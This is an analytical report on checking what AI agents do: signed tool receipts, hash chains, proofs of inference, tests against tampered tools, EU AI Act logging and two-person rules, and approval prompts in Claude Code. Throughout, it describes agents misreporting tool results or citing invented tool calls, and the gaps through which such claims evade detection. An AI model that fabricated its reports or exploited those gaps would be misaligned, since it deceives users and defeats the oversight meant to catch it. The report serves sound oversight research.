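The rule's benefit is even less clear. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* claims, without giving figures, that the model almost always reads a file before editing it anyway. If so, the rule mostly helps by catching files that have changed since the model read them. *Tools reference* gives no error rates for agents with or without the rule.

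A fair test would give one model the same tasks with and without the read requirement, while something else changes the files, and then count the wrong edits. Comparing Opus 4.6 with a newer model would mix the effect of the requirement with that of the model. Running one of the newer models on versions 2.1.207 and 2.1.208 would be a fairer comparison, although the versions also differ in other ways. Anthropic's decision to waive the requirement for newer models suggests that it no longer considers it worthwhile for them, but the documentation gives no figures to support this.

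## Signed receipts for tool calls

Claude Code's read gate keeps its evidence inside the harness, so a user who reads "I searched your mailbox" has no evidence beyond the model's statement. Tool receipts are records of tool calls, signed by the harness, that a separate program can compare with the model's answer. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes such a system, NabaOS, and reports that it detected 91% of the errors in a set of test answers while adding about 12 milliseconds per answer.

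### Hashes, authentication codes and keys

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which NabaOS uses, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If a harness stores the hash of a search result, anyone who later receives a copy can hash it and see whether it is identical to the original.

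But a hash doesn't show who made it. Anyone who invents a search result can also compute its hash. A message authentication code (MAC) solves this with a signing key, a long random number that the harness keeps secret. The harness computes a short code from the key and the message. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code for a new or altered message.

HMAC is a standard way to build such a code from an ordinary hash function H:

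HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m))

Here m is the message, K₁ and K₂ are two values derived from the key K, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. To check a message, a program with the same key repeats the calculation and compares the codes.

### How many emails from Alice?

Suppose a user asks how many emails they have from Alice, and the mailbox contains three. NabaOS handles the request like this:

1. The model requests the email search tool with Alice as the sender.
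2. The harness runs the search and creates a receipt with a unique identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the number of results (3), some extracted facts such as the sender's name, the time and the duration. It computes an HMAC and adds this to the receipt as the signature.
3. The harness gives the model the question, the search results and the receipt's identifier, but not the key. It also instructs the model to label each claim in its answer with the kind of evidence behind it and the receipt it relies on.
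4. The model answers "You have five emails from Alice", labels this as direct tool output and cites the receipt.
5. The verification program looks up the receipt, recomputes the HMAC and compares the claimed five with the recorded three.
6. The user sees the answer with a trust rating that reflects the mismatch. An operator can also have the system block such answers, which Basu suggests for software that trades on financial markets.

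If the model had skipped the search and cited an invented receipt, the lookup in step 5 would find nothing. If it had answered that there were no emails from Alice, the program would look for a recorded count of zero and find three. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference, so the program can only check that the emails it is based on exist. Basu takes these categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which distinguishes sources of knowledge such as perception, inference and testimony.

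The comparison covers the claimed count and facts, but apparently not the query the model sent to the tool. If Alice has sent forty emails but the model searched only last week's mail and found three, the claim "Alice has sent you three emails" would match the receipt. A search for a misspelled name would return nothing, and the receipt would support the claim that no emails exist. The receipt contains a hash of the input, but a program can't read the search terms from a hash.

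### The benchmark and its odd numbers

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Each scenario has a request, simulated tool outputs and an answer. The answer is clean in 600 scenarios and contains a planted error in the other 1,200, with 200 scenarios for each type of error.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A call to a tool that never ran | 94.2% |
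| "No results", although the tool returned some | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as another sender | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system had an overall detection rate of 91% and raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean answers. The best alternative, a classifier based on features of the answer's text, detected 68% with 10% false alarms. Asking the model twice and flagging differences detected 45% and took three to five seconds.

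The 5.8% miss rate for tools that never ran is hard to explain. Basu planted these errors by inserting a call identifier that appears in no tool output, and describes their detection as deterministic. Looking up a nonexistent identifier should fail every time, so the program should catch all of these errors. Missing labels don't seem to explain the misses. Models followed the labelling instruction in about 85% to 92% of cases, and a sentence such as "I also checked your calendar" contains no identifier to look up. But according to the paper, the program can catch fabricated calls without labels, and it treats unlabelled answers as having no evidence at all.

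The table has other problems. With 200 cases per type, every rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, and none of the six is. The six rates average about 87%, while the paper's rates for the four languages average about 91%, although both sets cover the same 1,200 answers. Repeated runs could explain the fractions, but not the gap between the averages. It seems safest to take the results to mean "most planted errors" and not to rely on differences of a few points.

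NabaOS checks for invented web sources by fetching the cited page again, which takes 200 to 500 milliseconds. Basu attributes the low rate to pages that change or refuse the request. A real page also passes this test even if the agent never opened it. A missing receipt would reveal this if the harness runs all the agent's tools. For an outside agent whose tool calls the harness can't see, fetching the page again may be the only option.

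The false alarms matter more in practice than in the benchmark, where two thirds of the answers are wrong. About 1,116 of the benchmark's answers were flagged, and 24 of those flags (2%) were false. If only 100 of 2,000 answers contained an error, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 91 correct flags and 76 false ones, so nearly half the flags would be false. Real answers could also be harder to check than answers with planted errors, because they may contain incidental numbers of the kind that caused Gurram's monitor to make mistakes.

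### What the signature adds

The paper prints the signature formula as follows:

```
HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, SECRET_KEY)
```

According to the paper, changing the result count invalidates the signature, but the signature formula includes neither the result count nor the extracted facts, the two fields that the verification program compares with the model's claims. Anyone who can write to the stored receipt could change the 3 to a 5 without invalidating the signature, and the false answer about Alice would pass. The hash of the output would reveal the change only to someone who had kept the output and counted the emails again. The mistake may be in the paper and not in the software, and adding both fields to the signed string fixes it.

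The signature probably contributed nothing to the 91%. The benchmark's errors are in the model's answers, and nobody tampers with the receipts, so comparing the answers with an ordinary unsigned log would have found the same mismatches. The signature becomes useful when the receipt leaves the harness, or when the agent can reach the place where the harness stores it, as coding agents with shell access often can.

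Signing adds little overhead. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) measured a similar design and found that a receipt took up 1,876 bytes and took 0.19 milliseconds to write and 0.47 milliseconds to verify. The receipts increased storage by 16.9%. Rerunning the agent's work to check it took 16.88 seconds on average.

### Receipts that an outsider can check

HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking. To verify the receipts of a company's agent, an auditor therefore needs the company's key, which could also be used to forge receipts. In a dispute, neither side can prove to a court which of them made a given receipt.

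Public-key signatures avoid this by using a pair of keys. The harness signs receipts with a private key that it never shares, and the company publishes the matching public key. Anyone, including the auditor, can use the public key to verify receipts but not to forge them.

The company itself can still forge receipts because it holds the private key. It can sign a receipt for a search that never took place, or replace an inconvenient receipt with a new one. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) raises this objection to receipts from model providers, since the signer is the party under suspicion.

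A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible because each entry's hash depends on both the entry and the previous hash. Real chains use a function such as SHA-256. In this simplified example, we multiply the previous hash by 3, add the number of emails found, and keep the last two digits. The starting value is 11, and the log contains three searches.

| Search | Emails found | Calculation | Hash |
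|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 11 + 3 = 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 × 36 + 12 = 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 × 20 + 7 = 67 | 67 |

The auditor writes down the last hash, 67. The company later changes the first result from 3 to 5 and recalculates the chain. The hashes are now 38, 26 and 85, and the last one no longer matches the auditor's note. If the company had deleted the third search instead, the chain would end in 20, which wouldn't match the note either.

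The company can easily hide its change under the toy rule. If it also changes the second result from 12 to 6, the second hash is 3 × 38 + 6 = 120, which gives 20 again, and the chain still ends in 67. With SHA-256, finding a second change that restores the original hash is practically impossible.

The chain gives no protection if the auditor never recorded the last hash, because the company could then recalculate everything without anyone noticing. An append-only public log deals with this by publishing each hash as it is created. Such logs usually use a Merkle tree, in which the software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 other hashes, which anyone can combine with the entry to recalculate the root. Independent witnesses can sign each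 root so that the operator can't show different versions of the log to different people.

None of this stops a company from logging a false receipt in the first place. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) addresses this by having the service that receives the call sign the receipt. In the example, the mail provider would sign a receipt stating that it received a search for Alice and returned three emails. It would encrypt the receipt for the user and publish it in a public log, where the user could find it through the access token the agent used. The agent and the company that runs it can't make such a receipt because they don't have the provider's key. If the agent claims a search it never made, the log contains no receipt for it.

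The drawback is that every mail provider, bank and register would have to take part. *VET Your Agent* (2025) includes a method that could work without their participation, in which a third party notarises the agent's encrypted connection to a website.

A company also has to make sure that every call goes through the signing software, even when that software crashes. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed permissions with a chained log, aims for 100% complete records even when its proxy restarts or its decision service fails. It also aims to keep the added delay to at most 5% of a tool's usual running time for 95% of the calls that need no human approval. Both figures are targets rather than results. EU law also requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but it sets its own requirements for what they should contain.

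### Proving the model's computation

Basu's title contrasts receipts with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For a language model, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement as

y = F(W, x, r)

The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's learned weights without disclosing them. It then computes a proof that the model with those weights produced an answer from the prompt and a random seed. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof. This would expose a provider who charges for a large model and secretly runs a small one.

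The proof wouldn't expose the false answer about Alice. The prompt contains three emails, and the model writes "five". If the committed weights produce "five" from this prompt, the statement being proved is true and the proof is valid. Basu makes this point about hallucinations in general, and Song lists the truth of external tool outputs among the things FlashProve-Next doesn't protect.

The contrast is less sharp for newer systems. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole agent run, including the tool results. For each result, it adds a proof that the result came from a particular website over an encrypted connection, or that a particular program computed it. Like a receipt, such a proof establishes that the email search ran and returned three emails, but the user doesn't have to trust the company that runs the agent. The user would still need something to compare the agent's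 claim of "five" with the three emails returned.

Basu also argues that zero-knowledge proofs are too slow. The paper says they take minutes per query and repeats a claim that one system, zkLLM, is "thousands of times slower than plain inference". In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens and 3.95 seconds to verify the proof, so "minutes" is right. Their results table gives no time for plain inference, but a rough estimate makes "thousands" plausible, since one such pass takes about 5 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, which the GPU in their experiments could probably finish in well under a second.

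A complete proof may take longer than the 803 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkLLM as covering only specific parts of the computation, whereas Sun and colleagues present it as proving the entire inference process.

Other papers exaggerate how long proofs take. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days to generate commitments. The 23 days come from multiplying the 986 seconds needed to commit to the model by 2,000, as if the provider had to do this for every token. According to Sun and colleagues, the provider commits only once per model. The 18-day estimate also assumes a separate proof for each token, but Wang and colleagues prove an entire transcript in a single pass. They report 99.74 seconds to prove a run by a coding assistant and 0.28 seconds to verify it.

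By November 2026 the claim of "thousands" was out of date for the best systems. Solberg's Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model. That proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, and Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proves about 110 tokens per second on one GPU for a 400-billion-parameter model, at 72 to 94 times the GPU cost of ordinary serving. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.

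These systems also prove a slightly different model from the original, because they replace its floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve doesn't support random sampling and handles at most 1,024 tokens of context. The results of a few email searches could easily exceed that limit.

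Basu's conclusion is more convincing than the overhead figures. A user of an email assistant probably worries more about getting a wrong number of emails than about a secret change of model, and a 12-millisecond comparison is more useful for detecting a wrong count than even a fast proof. The proof is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a company is running the approved model. The two methods can also be used together.

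### When the tool itself is wrong

Suppose the mail provider's search has a bug and returns three emails when Alice has sent four. The harness records three, the signature is valid, and the model's answer matches the receipt. The receipt proves that the search ran and returned three emails, but the answer is still wrong. In Basu's benchmark, 98.7% of the claims rated "Fully Verified" were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool's output was wrong. The tools were simulated, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often real tools are wrong.

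*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses one version of this problem, in which a tool starts out reliable and then changes. Agents often find tools in public registries through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. An agent chooses a tool by its description, so an attacker can copy a trusted tool's description and return different data. An update can also change a trusted tool.

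ProbeID tests a tool before an agent relies on it. When a company first approves the tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test inputs and stores the responses. Later, it resends some or all of those inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones, ignoring fields that are expected to change, such as timestamps. If the responses differ too much, ProbeID blocks the tool.

The researchers tried this on 16 agent tasks after replacing some tools with corrupted versions. To find which values were wrong, they repeated every call on the genuine tool with the same inputs.

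| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls compared with the genuine tool | 1,476 | 1,159 |
| Corrupted calls | 93 (6.3%) | 20 (1.7%) |
| Refused calls | none | 102 |
| Tasks with a corrupted value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

With genuine tools, the gate refused nothing. The benchmark's own task-success score was perfect in every condition, including the one where 15 of 16 tasks had received wrong data. Like Gurram's text matching, the score was based on apparent completion and did not detect the wrong data.

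More than half the tasks still received a wrong value, and all the wrong values came from two tools. One performs calculations on stored arrays of numbers, but the test inputs referred to an array that the tests had never created. The other accepts only seven distinct test inputs, and none of them triggered the changed behaviour. More testing with the same inputs wouldn't have helped with either tool.

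For other tools, the number of tests matters. If a tool responds wrongly to a share φ of inputs, the chance that m random tests include at least one such input is 1 − (1 − φ)^m. For a tool that is wrong on one input in twenty, 32 tests give an 81% chance. But one difference isn't always enough for the gate to refuse, because it allows for some variation. In a further study by Chen and colleagues, even the full set of tests let this kind of change through on 14 of 22 tools.

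Such changes also happen without an attacker. The researchers tested 59 real tools repeatedly over eleven weeks, and seven changed their responses even though the recorded software version stayed the same. Three were weather tools returning legitimate new data, and none showed signs of malice.

This makes the method a better fit for a calculator than for a supplier register, where the correct entries change whenever a supplier switches banks. If the test inputs include that supplier, the gate may count a correct response as a fault, and somebody has to approve a new set of stored responses. If the register had the wrong account number when the company recorded the responses, the gate would keep accepting that number and might refuse the tool once someone corrected the register. A full test can also take minutes on a slow remote tool.

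## Logs and two-person confirmation in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires both a human checkpoint and an audit trail for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database of photographs. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the system's log must identify both of them.

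The Act classifies these systems as high-risk, along with many systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It places some duties on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and others on the deployer, which uses it.

### What the two articles require

The two-person rule is in paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

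Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the two-person rule by the serious consequences a wrong match can have for a person. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital says that the two people may come from the same organisation and that one of them may be the person operating the system. It also says that it could be enough for the system's log to record the separate verifications automatically.

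The two-person confirmation rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are probably the fields where such systems matter most. The European Commission's *Article 26* still bars police who search recorded footage from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output, but it doesn't specify what else they need.

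The matching rule for logs is in paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 12*. For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people involved in verifying the result

Other high-risk systems must also record events automatically, but the article gives no such list for them. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Article 19 places a similar duty on providers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can set a different period.

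### Following one match

Suppose police are looking for a convicted robber who hasn't returned to prison after a day's leave, in a country that has not waived the two-person rule. They compare recorded footage from a railway station with a database that contains his photograph. Because they are searching for a particular person, Article 26 also requires them to request authorisation from a court or a similar authority, either in advance or within 48 hours. (The first identification of an unknown suspect, based on facts directly linked to the offence, needs no authorisation.)

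| Step | What the minimum log can prove |
|---|---|
| 1. An officer runs the search | When it started and ended |
| 2. The system compares the faces | Which database it used, but not which software version or how similar two faces had to be |
| 3. The system reports a match | Which camera image led to the match |
| 4. Officer A compares the two pictures and confirms | That A was involved in the verification |
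| 5. Officer B does the same | That B was involved in the verification |
| 6. A patrol stops the man | Nothing |

The minimum log for steps 4 and 5 includes names but not decisions or times. A log that also recorded each decision and its time could show that both officers confirmed the match and, together with the patrol's own records, that they did so before the patrol acted.

Even the better log couldn't show that the officers looked carefully or judged independently. Confirmations three seconds apart would be suspicious, but a ten-minute gap proves very little, since B may have spent the time on something else and then copied A.

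Two-person confirmation works much better when the officers judge independently. In an invented example, each officer rejects 80% of false matches. If they judge independently, both accept a false match in 20% × 20% = 4% of cases. If the second officer always follows the first, both accept it in 20% of cases, and the log looks the same. Adding a second officer takes working time and also blocks more correct matches. If each officer wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, two independent officers together block almost 10% of them. Hospitals have long used double checks of this kind, and this report covers the evidence from them later.

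The text also leaves open what happens when B rejects the match. Police could ask a third officer, C, and if C agrees with A, "at least two" people have confirmed it. With the same numbers and three independent officers, this raises the share of false matches that get through from 4% to 10.4%. The minimum log would name all three officers but wouldn't need to show that one of them rejected the match.

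How the provider and the deployer implement the rule determines whether it is a forcing function. The oversight measures must "ensure" that nobody acts before the match is confirmed, but the provider can either build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. A built-in measure could withhold the match from the patrol until two officers have confirmed it from their own accounts. A written procedure would not stop the officer at the screen from radioing the match to a colleague before it is confirmed. Officers could also get around built-in measures, for example by using a colleague's password.

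If the court refuses authorisation, police must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it, presumably including the camera image in the log. The deletion protects the people in the footage, but it also prevents anyone from checking later whether the match was correct.

### When the duties start

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

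Systems that are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use must now comply from 2 December 2027. Those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, under Annex I, must comply from 2 August 2028. Remote biometric identification is in Annex III, so the two-person rule and its log apply from December 2027. The Omnibus changed the timetable but not the wording of either rule, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows the same four log entries with the new dates.

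Many systems will have longer, because the duties apply to a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus applies this rule to the type and model, so a provider that sold the first unit in 2026 can still sell identical units in 2029 under the old conditions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company with an unchanged older system has no final date, although data protection law and the Act's prohibitions still apply.

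It will therefore be years before anyone can measure how many false matches the rule stops.

### The general duty to oversee

For other high-risk systems, Article 14 gives providers only a general duty to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much.

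These requirements don't prescribe a specific act before a decision. An employer that ranks job applicants with AI has to assign a competent person to oversee the system, but Article 14 doesn't require her to open an application before the company rejects it. The provider's instructions could require this, and deployers have to follow those instructions. Otherwise, she could open almost no applications without an obvious breach. A log also wouldn't show whether she was aware of automation bias.

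Some companies seem to take the duty even more lightly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence of who reviews, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, who they escalate problems to, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

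### Green's objection

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green doubts that better paperwork would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. The policies let governments use algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them.
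3. The condition therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place but makes its use look safe.
4. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

In the station example, two confirmations could make a wrongful arrest easier to defend, even if both officers barely looked. On this argument, a useless checkpoint is worse than none, because without it the police might not have been allowed to use the system.

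Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify using the algorithm at all and support any human oversight it proposes with empirical evidence. Second, the justification must undergo democratic review and be approved before the agency can adopt the algorithm.

The Act doesn't rely on overseers alone. Article 14 directs oversight especially at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and data quality, are applied. These requirements weaken step 3 because they should remove some of the algorithm's faults. They don't answer step 2, because the overseer still has to deal with the remaining risk.

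A better defence of the two-person rule is that it sets a much narrower task than most oversight policies. The officers have to decide whether two pictures show the same person. They may be bad at this, but evidence that people generally supervise algorithms poorly isn't enough to show that they are.

Human checkpoints can also be tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist for the two-person rule would cover whether the log contains two names. An experiment would mix known false matches into the officers' normal work and count how many both officers confirm, which gives the catch rate. Much of Green's argument still holds under this reply, because he also wants evidence that the oversight works. But the remedy for an untested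 checkpoint may be to test it, ideally before the police rely on it.

### Keeping a log and reading it

A log that nobody reads does not force anyone to check the matches. If officer B confirms every match without looking, the log will still be complete and the patrols will continue as before. The hash chains described earlier could prove that nobody has altered the log, but they could not prove that anyone has opened it.

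Most of the Act's logging duties concern making and keeping records. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates, which the logs are supposed to help with, but neither Article 12 nor Article 26 requires anyone to open the record of a particular match. Police must document each use in the case file and show that documentation to the supervisory authorities on request. They must also submit annual reports, but one report may combine several deployments. In practice, the record of a match will probably be opened only if someone has a reason to look, such as a complaint.

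Police may delete the logs before the person they stopped learns that a face match led to the stop. Suppose a patrol stops the wrong man in January and he learns why in August. If the police keep logs for only six months, he can no longer find out who confirmed the match.

A longer retention period would help him but would reduce other people's privacy, because each false match puts a stranger's image in the log for as long as the police keep the record. The minimum list limits this by requiring input data only for matches, so the log doesn't have to store the face of everyone who walked through the station. But a reviewer can't use a log with only that minimum to find out whether the system overlooked the robber.

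### Proof drills

Requiring an organisation to use its logs is one way to get them read. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, a March 2026 opinion piece in The Regulatory Review, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a regular exercise in which a team reconstructs one recent decision from its records within a fixed time. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. An independent reviewer must be able to follow the resulting file from beginning to end.

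The file needs four kinds of record. Applied to the station match, they would be:

- what happened: the camera image, the reported match, each officer's decision and the patrol's action, all with times
- the system in force: the software version, the settings and the approval of any important change to them
- the inputs that shaped the result: where the footage and the database photograph came from, in a form that the reviewer can verify
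- responsibility and follow-up: who was in charge of the review, which checks took place, how the system was performing at the time and what changed afterwards

A log with only the Act's minimum content would fail this drill because it would lack the settings, the officers' decisions and the patrol's action, which the police would have to find elsewhere. After a failed drill, the organisation has to assign someone to close the gap, and then repeat the exercise. Bouzoukas doesn't treat the failure as proof of wrongdoing.

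A regulator could use the same method by requesting one case, which takes far less work than auditing the whole system, but one case can easily miss a problem. If police can't reconstruct 10% of their matches, a single drill on a randomly chosen match has a 10% chance of exposing the problem, while twelve monthly drills have a 72% chance. The regulator or an outsider should choose the case, because an organisation that chooses its own will tend to pick one with good records.

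Bouzoukas reports no trials of the idea. A drill would also do more to increase the share of records that someone reads than to improve the original checks. The reviewer can compare the two pictures again and may discover that both officers confirmed an obvious mismatch, but if the match was correct, the reviewer can't tell from the file whether they looked. And the drill is a forcing function only if failing it has a consequence, such as barring the police from using the system until they pass.

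### What a shortened record leaves out

Bouzoukas would allow redaction or structured summaries to protect confidential data, as long as the evidence remains verifiable. That condition may be hard to meet. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how well AI models judge an agent's work when they see less of the record. They tested seven models on about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks, using four ways of instructing the models to judge.

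In one condition, the researchers replaced an earlier part of the record with a marker and kept the most recent steps. The models then misjudged, or gave no usable verdict on, 20.3% of the cases they had judged correctly with the full record. When they got the missing part back, they judged 79.8% of these cases correctly again. Failure rates were higher, at about 31%, when the researchers hid the steps inside a single summary action or behind a second agent that reported only its result.

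Some failures have causes other than the missing evidence. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of the lost judgments. Restoring the names and order of the actions, but not their inputs or results, recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83%. A list of events therefore helps a reviewer somewhat, but much of the useful evidence is in the inputs and results.

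A reviewer who can't reach a verdict can request the full record, whereas a wrong verdict may end the review. When the steps were hidden inside a summary action, models that judged directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of the previously correct cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Models that first had to identify their evidence failed more often overall, but they gave a wrong verdict in only 10.6% and no verdict in 24%.

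These reviewers were AI models, and the main test deleted part of the record instead of summarising it, so the percentages don't apply to a police inspector with a redacted file, though the inspector would probably face the same problem. If the police remove the two pictures for privacy and keep the names, times and decisions, an inspector can confirm that the procedure took place but can't tell whether the match was right. Keeping the pictures under restricted access, which Bouzoukas also suggests, would let the inspector check the match.

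## Approval prompts in a coding agent

The EU's two-person rule has no results yet, but Anthropic has measured a simpler human checkpoint, the approval prompt. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answering such prompts stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. A classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action, stopped 89%. Anthropic then made the classifier the default approver.

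### What the prompt asks of the user

According to the blogger danielart, when a coding agent is about to edit a file, the prompt shows the proposed change. The user can answer yes, no, or yes without being asked again about that kind of action. Prompts for shell commands, which are lines of text that run programs, usually give less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in existing products show only the raw command on a single line.

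To answer an approval prompt well, the user has to work out what the command will do and whether that belongs to the task, but the command's text may not be enough to tell. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever a project file called the Makefile lists under "clean". Depending on the project, this could delete temporary files or the source code and its history. The user would have to open the Makefile to find out, but can approve the command without doing so.

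### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, the company put the figure at 97%. It thinks such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex.

Users may well approve prompts without reading them, but a 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove it. If 5 of 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 995, and someone who never read a prompt would approve all 1,000. Real users reject more than either, but they presumably also reject harmless commands that they don't want, so the 3% they reject doesn't show how many dangerous ones they stop.

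Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, which is probably part of the explanation. But according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, the option for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and a user who picks it can tell Claude what to change. Many of these rejections are therefore likely to be ordinary revisions.

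*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an Anthropic measurement in which experienced users let more actions run automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have shifted their attention from the prompts to the agent's work.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to separate habit from justified trust. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on individual lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise over those months. The researchers lean towards habit as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality,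 and better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

### Users who remove the checkpoint

Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. An allow rule lets the harness run matching commands without asking. A rule for `npm test` covers one command, while `Bash(python:*)` covers every Python program, including one that deletes files. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Apparently as shares of all active terminal users, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one. Anthropic also found that 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

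For these users the occurrence rate is far below 100%, whatever their attention is like when a prompt does appear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

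Many programmers who review code carefully still approve some of an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the share was 61%. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help, since the share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. Heavier use doesn't seem to explain this difference, which remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

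Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue rather than a settled preference. The "don't ask again" option can save that fatigue as if it were a preference, since a user who is tired of prompts can make a permanent rule with one click.

### One dangerous command per session

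To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in approvals. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

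The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

Testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts stopped it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but the two figures come from different people because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show that prompt. If the timing wasn't random, testers who click through prompts quickly may have reached 50 more often, and their habits would explain part of the drop.

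Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. Even early in a session, the testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands.

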